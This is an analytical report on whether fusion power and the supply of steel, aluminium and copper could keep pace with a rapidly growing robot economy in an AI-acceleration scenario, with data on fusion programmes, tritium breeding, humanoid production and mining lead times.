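Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a gain above one. It first did so in December 2022, and in April 2025 a 2.1 MJ laser pulse made a fuel capsule release 8.6 MJ, a gain of about four. But the lasers draw roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, so the fusion energy was less than 3% of the electricity used. NIF also fires its most powerful shots less than once a day, while a laser power plant would need to fire several a second.

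Tokamaks can run for longer, but not yet at high power. France's WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025 but produced almost no fusion. Britain's JET released a record 69 MJ over five seconds in 2023, about a third of the energy its heaters put in.

A plant also has to make its own tritium, which barely exists in nature and has a half-life of about 12 years. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. If that neutron strikes lithium in a surrounding blanket, it can produce a new tritium nucleus. The breeding ratio, which is the amount of tritium made divided by the amount burned, has to exceed one, and no fusion machine has yet bred its own fuel. The blanket must also carry away heat, because the neutrons take 80% of the energy. Parts of a tokamak's wall have to withstand heat loads of around 10 MW per square metre.

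The neutrons gradually damage the machine. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the industry has yet to seriously address problems such as tritium breeding. He hopes the national laboratories will address them. He considers a pilot plant feasible in the 2030s, according to the magazine's article *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

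### The programmes in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. SPARC uses high-temperature superconducting magnets, whose stronger fields allow a smaller machine. In 2021 the company expected a gain above one by 2025, but it now aims for 2027. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive described SPARC as about 80% complete. A company article published later the same month, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), said operation would begin "in coming months".

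SPARC has a good chance of passing a gain of one, since its designers aimed for more than ten. Commonwealth Fusion Systems had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets by August and found them nearly identical. Shankland describes two ways to reach the goal, using either the full magnetic field with a fairly calm plasma or a weaker field with a plasma at higher pressure. SPARC will not generate electricity, but the company plans to do so with ARC, a 400 MW plant planned for Virginia in the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June and has applied for a grid connection, as August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?*.

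Helion, a company in Washington State, has promised power earliest. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other, then squeeze the merged ring with a magnetic pulse. As the plasma expands, it pushes back against the field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the plant needs no steam turbine. If the machine recovers a fraction *r* of the energy in the plasma, and a fraction *c* of the fusion energy stays there, it breaks even at

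Q = (1/r − 1) / c

With deuterium and tritium, *c* is 20%. Helion claims it can recover over 95% of the energy, which would put break-even at a gain of 0.26. The required gain would rise to 0.9 at 85% recovery and to 5 at 50%. The approach therefore depends on the recovery rate, which nobody outside the company has been able to check.

Helion first said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025) reported that the company expected Polaris to generate electricity later that year. Polaris has since reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium, but Helion has published no evidence of net electricity. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* now gives the goal as demonstrating "electricity production from fusion", which a machine could achieve while using more electricity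 than it made.

Helion is also building Orion, a 50 MW plant that will supply Microsoft. The company's *The world's first fusion power plant* gives 2028 for "initial operations". Helion used to predict that Orion would produce electricity by then, but *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company removed that prediction this year. At a conference, an executive ruled out full power in 2028. Mike Campbell, a fusion physicist at the University of California, San Diego, told E&E News that he would be happily surprised if Helion delivered power to the grid that year.

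Other physicists doubt that the design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner's group disputes a central assumption, that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons. John Slough, whose research gave rise to Helion, thinks that such violent collisions make the plasma too unstable. Helion replies that each pulse ends before the instabilities can grow or the nuclei cool. Helion may be right, but it publishes very little data, so net electricity from Polaris would be far better evidence than the company's models.

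The largest project is ITER, an international tokamak in southern France whose designers aim for 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. It will not generate electricity. Assembly is going well. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and Europe finished its last vacuum vessel sector in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews installed the seventh section in November and expect to place the last two by mid-2027. But under the schedule ITER adopted in 2024, research will not begin until 2034, and deuterium–tritium operation will not begin until 2039.

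China is building a smaller tokamak, BEST, in Hefei. Its builders plan to complete it in 2027 and demonstrate some electricity generation around 2030. China has built large projects quickly before, so BEST could overtake ARC. Britain expects its STEP prototype to operate around 2040. Pacific Fusion, a newer American company, recently broke ground on a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*.

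| Machine | Milestone | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Gain above one | 2025 | 2027 |
| ARC | First electricity | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| Polaris | Net electricity | 2024 | None given |
| Orion | First electricity | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028 |
| ITER | First plasma, now the start of research | 2016 | 2034 |
| BEST | Some electricity | About 2030 | About 2030 |

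Fusion would not be common in 2029 even if these programmes met their dates. If Orion succeeded on schedule, there would be one small fusion plant a few months after superintelligence arrived.

### Which delays superintelligence could shorten

AI has already improved some parts of fusion research. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation and then used it to control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets. In 2024, a Princeton-led team tested an AI controller on a tokamak in San Diego. The controller predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the machine to avoid it. Before NIF's successful shot in December 2022, a model trained on simulations and earlier shots estimated a 74% chance of ignition.

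These are measured gains in control and prediction, but they don't show how many months AI has taken off a programme. Superintelligence could probably speed up this work enormously, as well as magnet design and the search for better alloys. It would still need data from real plasmas wherever simulations were unreliable. Commonwealth plans to start SPARC at low power and raise it gradually, and each step depends on the results of the one before. Better analysis would reduce the number of steps but probably not eliminate them.

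Building a fusion machine takes longer than designing one. Commonwealth was founded in 2018 and spent about three years mainly on design before starting work on SPARC's site in 2021. By late 2026, SPARC had been under construction for more than five years. If AI could design a similar machine overnight in April 2028, and robots and well-directed crews built it in half the time SPARC's construction has taken so far, it would be ready around the start of 2031. To finish in 2028, they would have to build about ten times as fast as SPARC's builders.

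In arguing that factories could be converted rapidly, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, though they are very cautious about it. A data centre is much easier to build quickly than a fusion plant, because its builders buy chips and cooling units that factories already mass-produce. Commonwealth had to develop its magnets and build a factory to make them. Helion makes its own capacitors, and those for Polaris alone would fill 150 shipping containers. A superintelligent planner could order such parts earlier and from more suppliers, but someone would first have to build the machines that make them.

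Materials tests require neutron exposure that can't be sped up much without a stronger neutron source. Europe is building one in Spain, IFMIF-DONES, but it won't start operating until the 2030s. Engineers could avoid some of the tests by replacing a plant's inner wall every few months instead of proving that it lasts for years. Robots would make this more practical, but the plant would lose output during each replacement, and an unexpected failure could shut down every plant of the same design.

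Licensing may be the smallest of these obstacles, at least in the United States, where regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors. Helion passed its environmental review in 2025. Washington State granted Orion's licences for radioactive materials and air emissions in June 2026, according to Łysoń's *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (2026). A special economic zone could waive even these steps. Money isn't scarce either. Commonwealth raised another billion dollars in August, in the sector's largest funding round since the company's own in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

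### From one plant to 100 GW

Even after a successful first plant, fusion would take time to become common. Niek Lopes Cardozo, a Dutch fusion physicist, and colleagues have compared its prospects with the early growth of other energy sources. They argue that large plants with long construction times improve slowly, because engineers have to build and run one generation before they can apply its lessons to the next. Three generations would take 18 years if each took five years to build and one to test, but only four and a half if each took one year to build and six months to test. Lopes Cardozo therefore favours smaller reactors that companies can build quickly.

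Nuclear fission shows how fast a comparable industry has grown. World capacity rose from about 1 GW in 1960 to 100 GW in the late 1970s, doubling roughly every two and three-quarter years. Fission began with the advantages of years of military reactor building and a fuel that needed no breeding.

Fusion plants averaging 100 GW would supply about 3% of the world's present electricity, which is a modest reading of "commonplace". That would take 250 plants like ARC or 2,000 like Orion if they ran constantly at full output, or about 310 or 2,500 if they ran 80% of the time. In the reference case, 100 GW would power all the machines until autumn 2031.

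Tritium would limit how many ARC-like plants could start. If a third of the fusion energy became net electricity, a 400 MW plant would need 1.2 GW of fusion power and burn about 67 kg of tritium a year. The civilian stock is around 25 kg, nearly all from Canadian heavy-water fission reactors. Once a plant is running, its blanket should replace the tritium it burns, but the plant needs an initial supply to fill its pumps, storage and processing equipment. Estimates of that supply range from about 1 kg for compact designs to 10 kg or more for large ones.

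After the first few plants, the fleet can grow only as fast as it breeds surplus tritium. With a breeding ratio *b* and an initial supply of *I* kilograms per plant, the fastest growth rate per year is

g = 67 × (b − 1) / I − 0.056

where the last term accounts for radioactive decay. The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| Initial supply per plant | Breeding ratio 1.02 | Breeding ratio 1.05 |
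|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 kg | 21 months | 8 months |
| 10 kg | 9 years | 2.5 years |

In the best case shown, 25 kg of tritium would start 25 plants, and breeding would allow 250 about eight months later. With 3 kg per plant and a breeding ratio of 1.05, the same 25 kg would start only eight plants, and reaching 250 would take more than three years. Tritium therefore doesn't rule out rapid growth, but growth could be much slower if blankets breed slightly less tritium than expected, and no one has measured how much a full blanket breeds. Governments could also make more tritium in fission reactors, as the United States already does for its nuclear weapons.

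The blanket needs lithium-6, which makes up about 7.5% of natural lithium. Commonwealth's design uses a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine. If each plant held 500 tonnes of this salt, with its lithium enriched to 90% lithium-6, 250 plants would need about 13,500 tonnes of lithium-6. That is most of the lithium-6 in a year's world lithium production. American weapons plants enriched only about 440 tonnes of lithium during the Cold War, using a process that spilled large amounts of mercury. Designs that work with less-enriched lithium would ease the problem. Beryllium could be harder to find, because the same plants would contain about 11,500 tonnes of it, more than 30 years of present world production. Other blanket designs use lead instead.

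Production of superconducting tape would also have to grow from a tiny base. SPARC uses roughly 10,000 km of tape, and ARC is larger, so 250 plants would need at least 2.5 million km. Even if factories now make 10,000 km a year, which is probably a generous estimate, they would need more than seven years to produce enough if they doubled output annually. To finish in 20 months, they would have to double output every two months. The tape is mostly copper and a nickel alloy, with a superconducting layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so the difficulty is building coating machines rather than finding raw materials.

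Orion-like plants would avoid several of these limits. They need no superconducting magnets, and Helion wants to make them in factories as standard modules. It plans eventually to burn deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium that comes from the decay of tritium and is itself extremely scarce. Helion intends to breed the helium-3. However, the reaction needs about 200 million degrees, and Slough sees no way for the design to reach that temperature. If each of 2,000 plants needed as many capacitors as Polaris, the capacitors would fill 300,000 shipping containers. That would be a large order for a specialised industry, but not if robots could expand the industry as fast as car factories.

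The robot economy could do without fusion for several years. Today's solar factories, running at full output, could add 100 GW of average power in about four months. Binder leaves fusion out of his fast-growing power system because large fusion plants would probably take too long to build. Fusion would be more useful where land was scarce or sunlight weak, as in the overcrowded zones of the race ending.

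### What would make 2029 credible

The strongest argument for the 2029 date is that superintelligence would start with machines that people had nearly finished. By April 2028, SPARC could have a year of data, BEST could be complete, and Orion could be close to starting. AI might only need to correct a flaw in one of these designs and then direct factories to copy it. Military competition would justify waste that no power company would accept, such as building hundreds of copies before the first had run for a year. The AIs might also find a much simpler kind of fusion machine that existing factories could produce, and nothing in physics rules that out.

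This path has the best chance with small modules. If Polaris produced net electricity in 2027 and Orion then exported power for several weeks in 2028, building 2,000 copies of Orion by the end of 2029 would be a manufacturing problem, similar in kind to the robot boom. A gain above ten in SPARC would be a great achievement but would leave the 2029 date in doubt, because a tokamak plant would still need a proven blanket, tritium and far more tape. Convincing evidence for tokamaks would be a blanket with a measured breeding ratio above 1.05, working in a machine whose main parts were already in serial production.

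## Steel and aluminium for robots and factories

Whatever powers a robot economy, its machines, factories and power plants need metal, mostly steel and aluminium. The world produced 1,849 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, gives world output of about 74 million tonnes for primary aluminium, which is made from ore instead of scrap. The International Aluminium Institute's count, reported in Mysteel's *IAI* (2026), is 73.78 million tonnes.

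Global steel output fell 0.8% year on year in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Steel output rises as global production falls*. Aluminium output fell 0.6% over the same period, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *За 10 месяцев 2026 года мировое производство алюминия снизилось еще на 0,6%* (2026).

### What robots weigh and contain

Most current humanoids weigh between 35 and 90 kg. The G1, a small model from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 35 kg, and the company's taller H1 weighs 47 kg. Tesla aimed for 57 kg with Optimus, but its 2022 prototype weighed 73 kg. The American company Figure's second robot weighs 70 kg. The 70 kg in the reference case is therefore realistic for an adult-sized robot but somewhat high for the small models that sell best today.

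Manufacturers publish little about the materials in their robots, but research robots give some idea. *Surena-V* (2025) describes a 73 kg humanoid with a core structure of aluminium alloy and carbon fibre. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a smaller robot with most of its main parts made of aluminium and its gearboxes and linkages made of a hard tool steel. The research firm IDTechEx estimates in Industry Europe that actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, make up about 56% of a humanoid's weight. Actuators contain steel and aluminium alloys, along with copper and magnets. A 70 kg robot might plausibly contain 28 kg of aluminium and 21 kg of steel, and the rest would be batteries, plastics, electronics and other metals.

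Other machines contain much more steel. A large robot arm in a car plant weighs over a tonne, most of it cast iron, steel and aluminium, while a small arm for light assembly can weigh 20 kg. A 1.5-tonne car contains roughly 900 kg of iron and steel and 180 kg of aluminium.

### How many humanoids companies are building

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. That growth implies a doubling time of about seven months.

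Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) attributes more than 19,000 of these to China. The highest and lowest counts differ by less than five months of growth, so the choice between them hardly affects a forecast for 2030.

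DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth in humanoid sales. These sales show that companies can build humanoids in larger numbers, but not that the robots can do factory work.

Bank of America expected 90,000 robot shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, meeting the 2026 forecast would require more than three times as many shipments in the fourth quarter as in the third. The 2030 forecast could still be too low, because output would reach 1.2 million a year even if its doubling time lengthened to almost eleven months.

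Epoch AI studied how fast humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and people still ran the factories. Past surges in demand, such as those for tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, suggested 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. A study of components gave a lower range of 5 to 15 million.

The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Epoch AI assumed that each humanoid would use six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, both designs for heavily loaded joints. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Output would have to rise 10- to 30-fold to support 5 to 15 million robots a year. Allowing also for the time needed to build factories, Epoch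 AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

In the reference case, factories make 12 million machines a year two years earlier, and 48 million a year by the end of 2030. If they were all humanoids, 12 million machines would need 24 times the present output of both kinds of reducer. *AI 2027* counts many simpler machines as robots, so fewer reducers would be needed. Epoch AI thinks factories could also be making 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and far more drones. Reducers are steel parts that need precise machining but little metal, so robot makers would run short of machine tools for cutting gears long before they ran short of steel.

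### Metal in the machines themselves

The table shows how much metal the first 12 million machines would contain. It also shows when the yearly need for metal would equal the world's 2025 output if that need doubled every year from the end of 2028.

| Machines and metal | First year (million tonnes) | Share of 2025 output | Doublings to reach all of it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, steel | 0.25 | 0.01% | 12.8 | Late 2041 |
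| Humanoids, aluminium | 0.34 | 0.5% | 7.8 | Autumn 2036 |
| Vehicle-like machines, steel | 10.8 | 0.6% | 7.4 | Mid-2036 |
| Vehicle-like machines, aluminium | 2.2 | 2.9% | 5.1 | Early 2034 |

These results depend only moderately on the assumed mix of materials. If vehicle-like machines were made entirely of steel, building them would take 18 million tonnes in the first year, and demand would match today's output after 6.7 doublings, in the second half of 2035. If humanoids were made entirely of aluminium, they would need all of today's output by mid-2035. Aluminium becomes scarce sooner in both cases because the world makes 25 times as much steel.

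### Factories, power plants and everything upstream

Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid robot factory produces about 0.09 robots per square foot of floor a year, nearly the same as a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, roughly one robot per square metre a year, the first year's output needs about 12 million square metres of assembly plant.

A single-storey factory contains roughly 100 kg of steel per square metre, counting the frame, the cladding and the reinforcing bars in the concrete floor. Presses, conveyors and machine tools might double this, and heavy overhead cranes would need a stronger frame. At 200 kg per square metre, 12 million square metres of factory would take 2.4 million tonnes of steel.

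Solar farms need about 50 tonnes of steel per megawatt of panels, mainly for posts and mounting frames, though this varies from about 35 to 70 tonnes depending on the design. They also need about 10 tonnes of aluminium per megawatt, mainly for panel frames. A combined-cycle gas plant needs about 30 tonnes of steel per megawatt. Supplying the first year's 12 GW would take 2.4 million tonnes of steel with solar farms or 0.4 million with gas plants.

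For power lines, the table uses the amounts of metal in Binder's design for a 1,000 km line. Ordinary lines would probably need more.

| Item for the first year's machines | Steel (million tonnes) | Aluminium (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly plants and their equipment | 2.4 | Little |
| Solar farms, 48 GW | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Power lines, 1,000 km | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **Total including humanoids** | **5.2** | **0.9** |
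| **Total including vehicle-like machines** | **15.8** | **2.7** |

The steel needed around a humanoid is thus about 20 times what the robot itself contains. For vehicle-like machines, it is less than half of what the machine contains.

Even these totals leave out most of the robot economy. Assembly plants buy parts from other factories, which depend on steelworks, mines, railways and ports. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, construction and machinery make up a far larger share than robots.

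The steel already in use in rich countries gives a rough idea of how much would be needed to support the robots' work. These countries have about 12 tonnes in use per person, in everything from bridges to washing machines, or about 24 tonnes per worker. If a third of that is in factories, machinery, power systems and freight transport, each worker relies on about 8 tonnes. At the same amount per robot, 12 million robots would need 96 million tonnes in the first year. Rich countries also have about half a tonne of aluminium in use per person, so the same calculation gives 4 million tonnes.

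At one doubling a year, these needs would equal all current steel and aluminium output by spring 2033. The estimate is probably too high for the first year or two, when many robots would take over jobs in existing plants and need few new buildings. It becomes more realistic as the robot economy outgrows the plants it can buy. Designers could reduce the 8 tonnes by leaving out offices and making equipment lighter and less durable, as Binder proposes. Halving that figure would delay the shortage by one year.

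### Taking metal from cars and construction

A robot economy could start with existing steelworks, which can make about 600 million tonnes a year more than they sell, largely because Chinese companies built more capacity than they need now that construction has slowed. Other users could also give up some steel. Of the 1,718 million tonnes of finished steel that the world used in 2025, 52% went into buildings and infrastructure, 16% into mechanical equipment and 12% into motor vehicles, according to worldsteel. Diverting half of the steel for construction and vehicles would free 550 million tonnes a year. Together with the idle capacity, this would provide about 1,150 million tonnes a year.

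Aluminium smelters have much less spare capacity. Merrill estimates world capacity at 79.7 million tonnes, less than 6 million above output in 2025. In the United States, transport takes 36% of aluminium and building 13%. If the shares were the same worldwide, diverting half of both would free 18 million tonnes, or about 24 million with the spare capacity included. Drinks cans and other packaging take another 24% of American aluminium, and manufacturers could replace much of that with glass, plastic or steel.

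The table shows when the reference case would use up these supplies.

| What the estimate includes | Steel runs short | Aluminium runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, assembly plants, solar farms and lines | Autumn 2036 | Autumn 2033 |
| Vehicle-like machines, assembly plants, solar farms and lines | Early 2035 | Early 2032 |
| All the industry around each machine | Summer 2032 | Summer 2031 |

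Robot makers could easily outbid carmakers for aluminium. At the American price in 2025, about $4 a kilogram, the aluminium in a humanoid would cost around $110. The parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 that year, according to Fortune. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000 and attributes 40–60% of the cost to actuators and 5–10% to the structure. Steel for the surrounding industry would cost more, perhaps $6,000 for 8 tonnes, but factory builders could still pay well above today's price.

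Scrapped vehicles could also provide steel. The world's roughly 1.5 billion road vehicles contain around 1,350 million tonnes of it. Melting them all down would supply the whole robot economy until about mid-2032, on the 8-tonne estimate. After that, scrap would help little, because in an economy that doubles every year, nearly all machines are too new to scrap, and the few old enough were built when the economy was much smaller. Electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, made 30% of the world's steel in 2025, but a robot economy would have to make most of its steel from ore.

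### The fastest growth on record

Once diverting metal from other uses is no longer enough, industry has to build many more steelworks and smelters. The world steel figures come from worldsteel, and the others come from historical industry statistics.

| Industry and period | Yearly output, start to end (million tonnes) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World steel, 1950–1970 | 189 to 595 | 5.9% | 12 years |
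| World steel, 2000–2010 | 850 to 1,435 | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2005 | 128 to 356 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Chinese steel, 2005–2010 | 356 to 639 | 12% | 5.9 years |
| Chinese aluminium, 2000–2010 | 2.8 to 16.2 | 19% | 4 years |
| US aluminium, 1939–1943 | 0.15 to 0.84 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| US aluminium, 1941–1943 | 0.28 to 0.84 | 73% | 1.3 years |

American aluminium output during the Second World War came closest to doubling every year. The government paid for new smelters because it needed aircraft, Alcoa built and ran most of them, and large new dams supplied much of the power. But output at the 1943 peak was only about 1% of what the world produces now, and it fell once the military had enough metal. China's steel industry is better evidence of how fast a large industry can grow. It added 228 million tonnes of yearly output in five years, three quarters of the world's increase.

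If existing users kept all their steel and each new machine needed 8 tonnes around it, world steel output would have to grow by 17% in 2031, 29% in 2032 and 45% in 2033. Aluminium output would have to grow at nearly the same rates. From 2032 on, both industries would have to grow faster than China's steel industry did in its best five years, and steel would do so from a base about 20 times as large as China's was. Steel output would have to rise by 768 million tonnes in 2032 alone, more than three times what China added between 2000 and 2005.

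In emergencies, output of finished goods has grown faster than output of metals. Epoch AI found that American output of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every eight months. Car factories could switch to military equipment, but no other kind of plant could be turned into an aluminium smelter. Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison for metals because it also needed new plants. Its output grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, but creating the industry still took four years.

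### Power and time for new smelters

Smelters make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten salt and passing a strong current through it, which takes about 15 MWh per tonne. Producing 74 million tonnes a year uses about 1,110 TWh, or 4% of the world's electricity. Doubling output would take as much again, nearly ten times the growth in American generation in 2026. Solar farms at sunny sites would need about 500 GW of panels to supply the extra power, more than eight months of shipments at the 2025 rate. They would also need a lot of storage, because the metal and salt solidify if the power stays off for more than a few hours.

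Smelting the aluminium for one humanoid takes about 420 kWh, as much energy as the robot uses in two and a half weeks of work. The surrounding industry needs far more. Steelmaking takes an average of 20.95 gigajoules per tonne, according to worldsteel, so making 96 million tonnes in a year would require an average of 64 GW, more than five times the 12 GW that the first year's machines draw. Most of this energy comes from coal, so the grid would not have to supply all of it.

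New plants are slow to build by the standards of the reference case. A steelworks with blast furnaces usually takes three to five years, and a mill with electric furnaces about two. Aluminium smelters take two to three years in most countries and about one in China. Even restarting idle equipment takes months. Merrill describes an American smelter whose owner announced in August 2025 that it would restart more than 50,000 tonnes of yearly capacity, with full production planned for mid-2026.

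If a steelworks took three years to build, an industry that doubled every year would need seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Providing enough furnaces, cranes and rolling mills at once would be harder than supplying the steel for them. In Binder's tables, the industry needs less than three weeks to make the steel for its own expansion. Robots working day and night could shorten construction, but a robot economy that expected a shortage in 2032 would still have to start building well before then.

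Policy also limits aluminium production. China supplied almost all of the industry's growth for most of the past two decades, but its output is close to the cap of 45 million tonnes a year that the government set in 2018, according to S&P Global. The government could lift the cap for a special economic zone. Otherwise, new smelters would have to be in countries such as India and Indonesia, which have built far fewer.

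The ore would last longer than the spare capacity. Merrill puts the world's resources of bauxite, the main aluminium ore, at 55 to 75 billion tonnes, enough for roughly 12 to 17 billion tonnes of metal. That would last about two centuries at present output, but only about seven years if output doubled every year. Clay and other common rocks also contain aluminium, but extracting it takes more energy and more complex plants.

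## Copper and critical minerals

Iron and aluminium are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so their supply depends mainly on how fast robots can build processing plants. Copper is roughly a thousand times rarer, and nearly every motor, transformer and cable contains it. Its supply depends on both the size of the deposits and the speed of mining, and these two factors lead to different conclusions.

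### Copper in the ground and copper per year

*Copper* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts 2025 mine output at 23 million tonnes and reserves at 980 million. Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes, nearly all of it still in use. On that estimate, doubling the world's capital stock in the same proportions would take another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of present output. The copper industry usually estimates that only about two thirds of past output is still in use, which would shorten the time to 23 years.

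The deposits look large or small depending on how fast output grows. In the table, identified resources include reserves. The resource figures account for about 200 million tonnes mined since the Geological Survey's 2015 assessment.

| Copper | Million tonnes | Years at 2025 output | Years if output doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 43 | 4.9 |
| All identified resources | 1,300 | 57 | 5.3 |
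| Identified and estimated undiscovered resources | 4,800 | 210 | 7.2 |

At today's proportions, copper reserves would be enough for an economy about 2.2 times its present size, and total copper resources for one seven times its present size. The economy could therefore double just under three times before designers had to use proportionally less copper. The reference case has far too few machines to reach this limit by 2035, even counting all the industry around them.

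### Poorer ore

Long before the deposits ran out, miners would have to use poorer ore. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the rock that a mine must dig and grind for each tonne of metal. Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne is inversely proportional to the grade:

capital per tonne = today's capital per tonne × (0.5% / grade)

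Smelting costs don't rise in this way, because a mill first removes most of the waste rock and sends smelters a concentrate of about 30% copper, whatever the ore's grade. Some published estimates are lower than his assumption and others are higher. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises the energy needed for the whole chain, including smelting, by only about half. Other studies find that mining and milling costs alone more than double, because poor ore often needs finer grinding.

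The table shows how far the grade would fall if copper use grew in step with the economy.

| Size of the economy | Total copper mined (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because it requires more copper than the Geological Survey estimates exists in deposits of any kind, and because ordinary mills become impractical for ore with less than about 0.2% copper.

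Costs might also jump instead of rising smoothly. In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. In ore deposits, they form their own minerals, which a mill can separate from the crushed rock. Everywhere else, single atoms of the metal sit inside the crystals of common rock and can only be extracted by breaking down the rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner thought there was little metal between these two forms. This gap, called the mineralogical barrier, probably lies near a concentration of 0.1% for copper. It should also exist for nickel, cobalt, tin, zinc and lead, but not for iron, aluminium or silicon.

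Binder expects mining costs for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to rise two- to threefold over the first several doublings, and for iron by about half. In his model, this lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week. The effect is small because mines are a small part of the capital behind a new factory. If metal mines made up 1% of that capital, tripling their cost would add 2% to the total.

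### Money and time

This result answers the objection that poor ore would make growth too expensive, but not the objection that mines open slowly, because the model assumes an average delay of six months for structures of every kind.

Real mines take much longer. According to the newsletter article *Let's get critical*, the average time from discovery to first production is about 18 years, up from about 12 in the 2000s, and is closer to 30 in the United States. These figures agree with S&P Global's surveys of mine lead times. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 260,000-fold in 18 years, so a robot economy could not rely on deposits that prospectors had yet to find.

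At first, industrial growth wouldn't have to wait the usual 18 years from discovering a copper deposit to producing from it. Companies already know of 1.3 billion tonnes of copper, and construction takes only two to four of those years. Most of the rest goes to exploration, studies, permits and raising money. Superintelligent planners could do the studies quickly, and a special economic zone could waive the permits for deposits inside it. Kakula, a very rich deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo, took only about five years from discovery to production. Expanding an existing mine is usually faster still because the pit, roads and power lines are already there.

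Binder's treatment of delays allows a rough estimate of how much a three-year construction time would slow growth. Capital that produces nothing for its first *L* years counts as e^(gL) times as much capital, where *g* is the growth rate. The average delay would be a year and a half, so at a growth rate of 0.79 the factor is 3.3. If metal mines were 1% of all capital, poor ore tripled that share, and the delay multiplied it by a further 3.3, the economy would need about 9% more capital and would grow roughly a tenth more slowly.

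Growth can therefore be fast even though mines are slow to build, but only if construction starts early enough. In the reference case, builders would have to start on mines in 2028 to meet demand in 2031. The zones in *AI 2027* don't open until 2028, and the story doesn't mention mines before then.

Copper mining has never grown nearly as fast as required. World output rose from about 0.5 million tonnes in 1900 to 23 million in 2025, an average of 3.1% a year, which means it doubled every 23 years. Since 2000, it has grown by only 2.2% a year.

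### The market in 2026

Copper mines produced 17.1 million tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, 0.9% less than a year before, according to figures from the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, reported in ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство рафинированной меди за девять месяцев выросло на 1,4%* (2026). In April, the group had forecast 1.6% growth for the year (JM Financial Services, *Market Speaks*, 2026).

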